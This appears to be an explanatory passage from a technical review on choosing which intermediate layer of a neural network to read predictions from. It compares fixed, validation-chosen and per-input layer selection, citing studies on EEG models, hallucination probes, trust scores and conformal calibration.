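A user who wants an answer from a middle layer could use the same layer every time, use validation data to choose one, or choose a layer for each input.

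| Rule | What the user needs beforehand | What the user needs for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed middle layer | Evidence from similar networks and tasks | That layer's representation |
| Layer chosen on validation data | Labelled examples similar to future inputs | That layer's representation |
| Layer chosen for each input | A selection rule tested on labelled examples | Several layers' representations and the signal that the rule uses |

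Using **one fixed layer** is the easiest rule to apply. The best evidence for it comes from language models, where probing the normalised vectors at 60% depth recovered most of the possible gain. But a good depth for one model or task may be poor for another. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used linear probes to detect when language models make things up, and the best layer varied across three models and three datasets.

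In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) compared choosing a layer on validation data with choosing it on the test data. They fitted linear probes to six models of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain, and to untrained copies of those models. They used three datasets, which gave 36 comparisons. Choosing the layer on the test data rather than the validation data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, on a scale from 0 to 1.

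In 9 of the 36 comparisons, a middle layer beat the last layer when the researchers chose it on the test data but did clearly worse when they chose it on validation data. In 11, a real advantage remained. The largest advantage was 0.202, but the untrained copy of that model showed a similar pattern, so the advantage came from the model's architecture rather than its training.

Choosing a layer by its validation score can also fail. When one model was used to recognise Alzheimer's disease, the layer with the best validation score scored 0.139 worse than the last layer on the test data. The validation set had only 157 short recordings, and the test recordings came from just four people. With so few examples, it might be better to keep the last layer unless a middle layer has a much better validation score.

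Averaging predictions from several layers reduces the risk of relying on a single bad one. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* splits the labelled training data into five parts and tests each layer's probe on each part after fitting it to the other four. It then averages the predictions of the best layers' probes. This method needs no separate validation set, but it still needs labelled examples.

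**Choosing a layer for each input** could recover the most correct answers, because the best layer varies between inputs, but the evidence for it is the weakest. In VGG-16, early exit based on confidence recovered only 1.8 of the 16 points that a perfect choice would have gained.

Some signals can indicate that an answer is doubtful without identifying a better one. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) measured how well a classifier's answer agrees with a modified nearest-neighbour rule. This measure, the trust score, separated right answers from wrong ones consistently better than the classifier's own confidence did. A user could pass low-scoring inputs to a person instead of deciding which layer is right.

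Other methods select a layer, but for a different purpose. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) chooses among several layers without labels, picking the one that would need the smallest adjustment to make its predictions more certain. It chooses once per batch, so every image in a batch uses the same layer.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, choose a layer for each image to remove the influence of a misleading detail, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer, they replace the representation of the background with the one from a matching image without the water. Suppose the score for "water bird" is 8 with the water and 4 without it. If the replacement lowers the score from 8 to 5, it has removed (8 − 5) / (8 − 4) = 75% of the water's effect. This percentage drops in later layers because the water's influence has spread to other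 parts of the representation.

A selector is trained to predict a suitable layer before this drop, or to leave the image alone if no layer is suitable. Training requires pairs of images with and without the misleading detail, and using the selector requires knowing where in the image the detail is. The selected layer is the best place to edit the representation, but that layer's own prediction may still be wrong.

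Calibrating each layer separately might be a more direct way to choose between their answers. In the example of the bird in flight, "bird" had 6 of 10 votes at h₂ and "aeroplane" had 8 of 10 at h₃. Suppose 40% of calibration images have at least four neighbours against their true class at h₂, but only 5% have at least two against it at h₃. The p-values are then 0.4 for "bird" at h₂ and 0.05 for "aeroplane" at h₃. Six votes is normal for a correct answer at h₂, but eight is unusually low for one at h₃.

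DkNN calibrates only the total over all layers, so its results cannot show whether this rule would pick the right layer more often. Choosing a layer after seeing the p-values also weakens the conformal guarantee. If the user builds a separate set of plausible classes at each of three layers, each with a 5% error rate, the set from the chosen layer could miss the true class up to 15% of the time.
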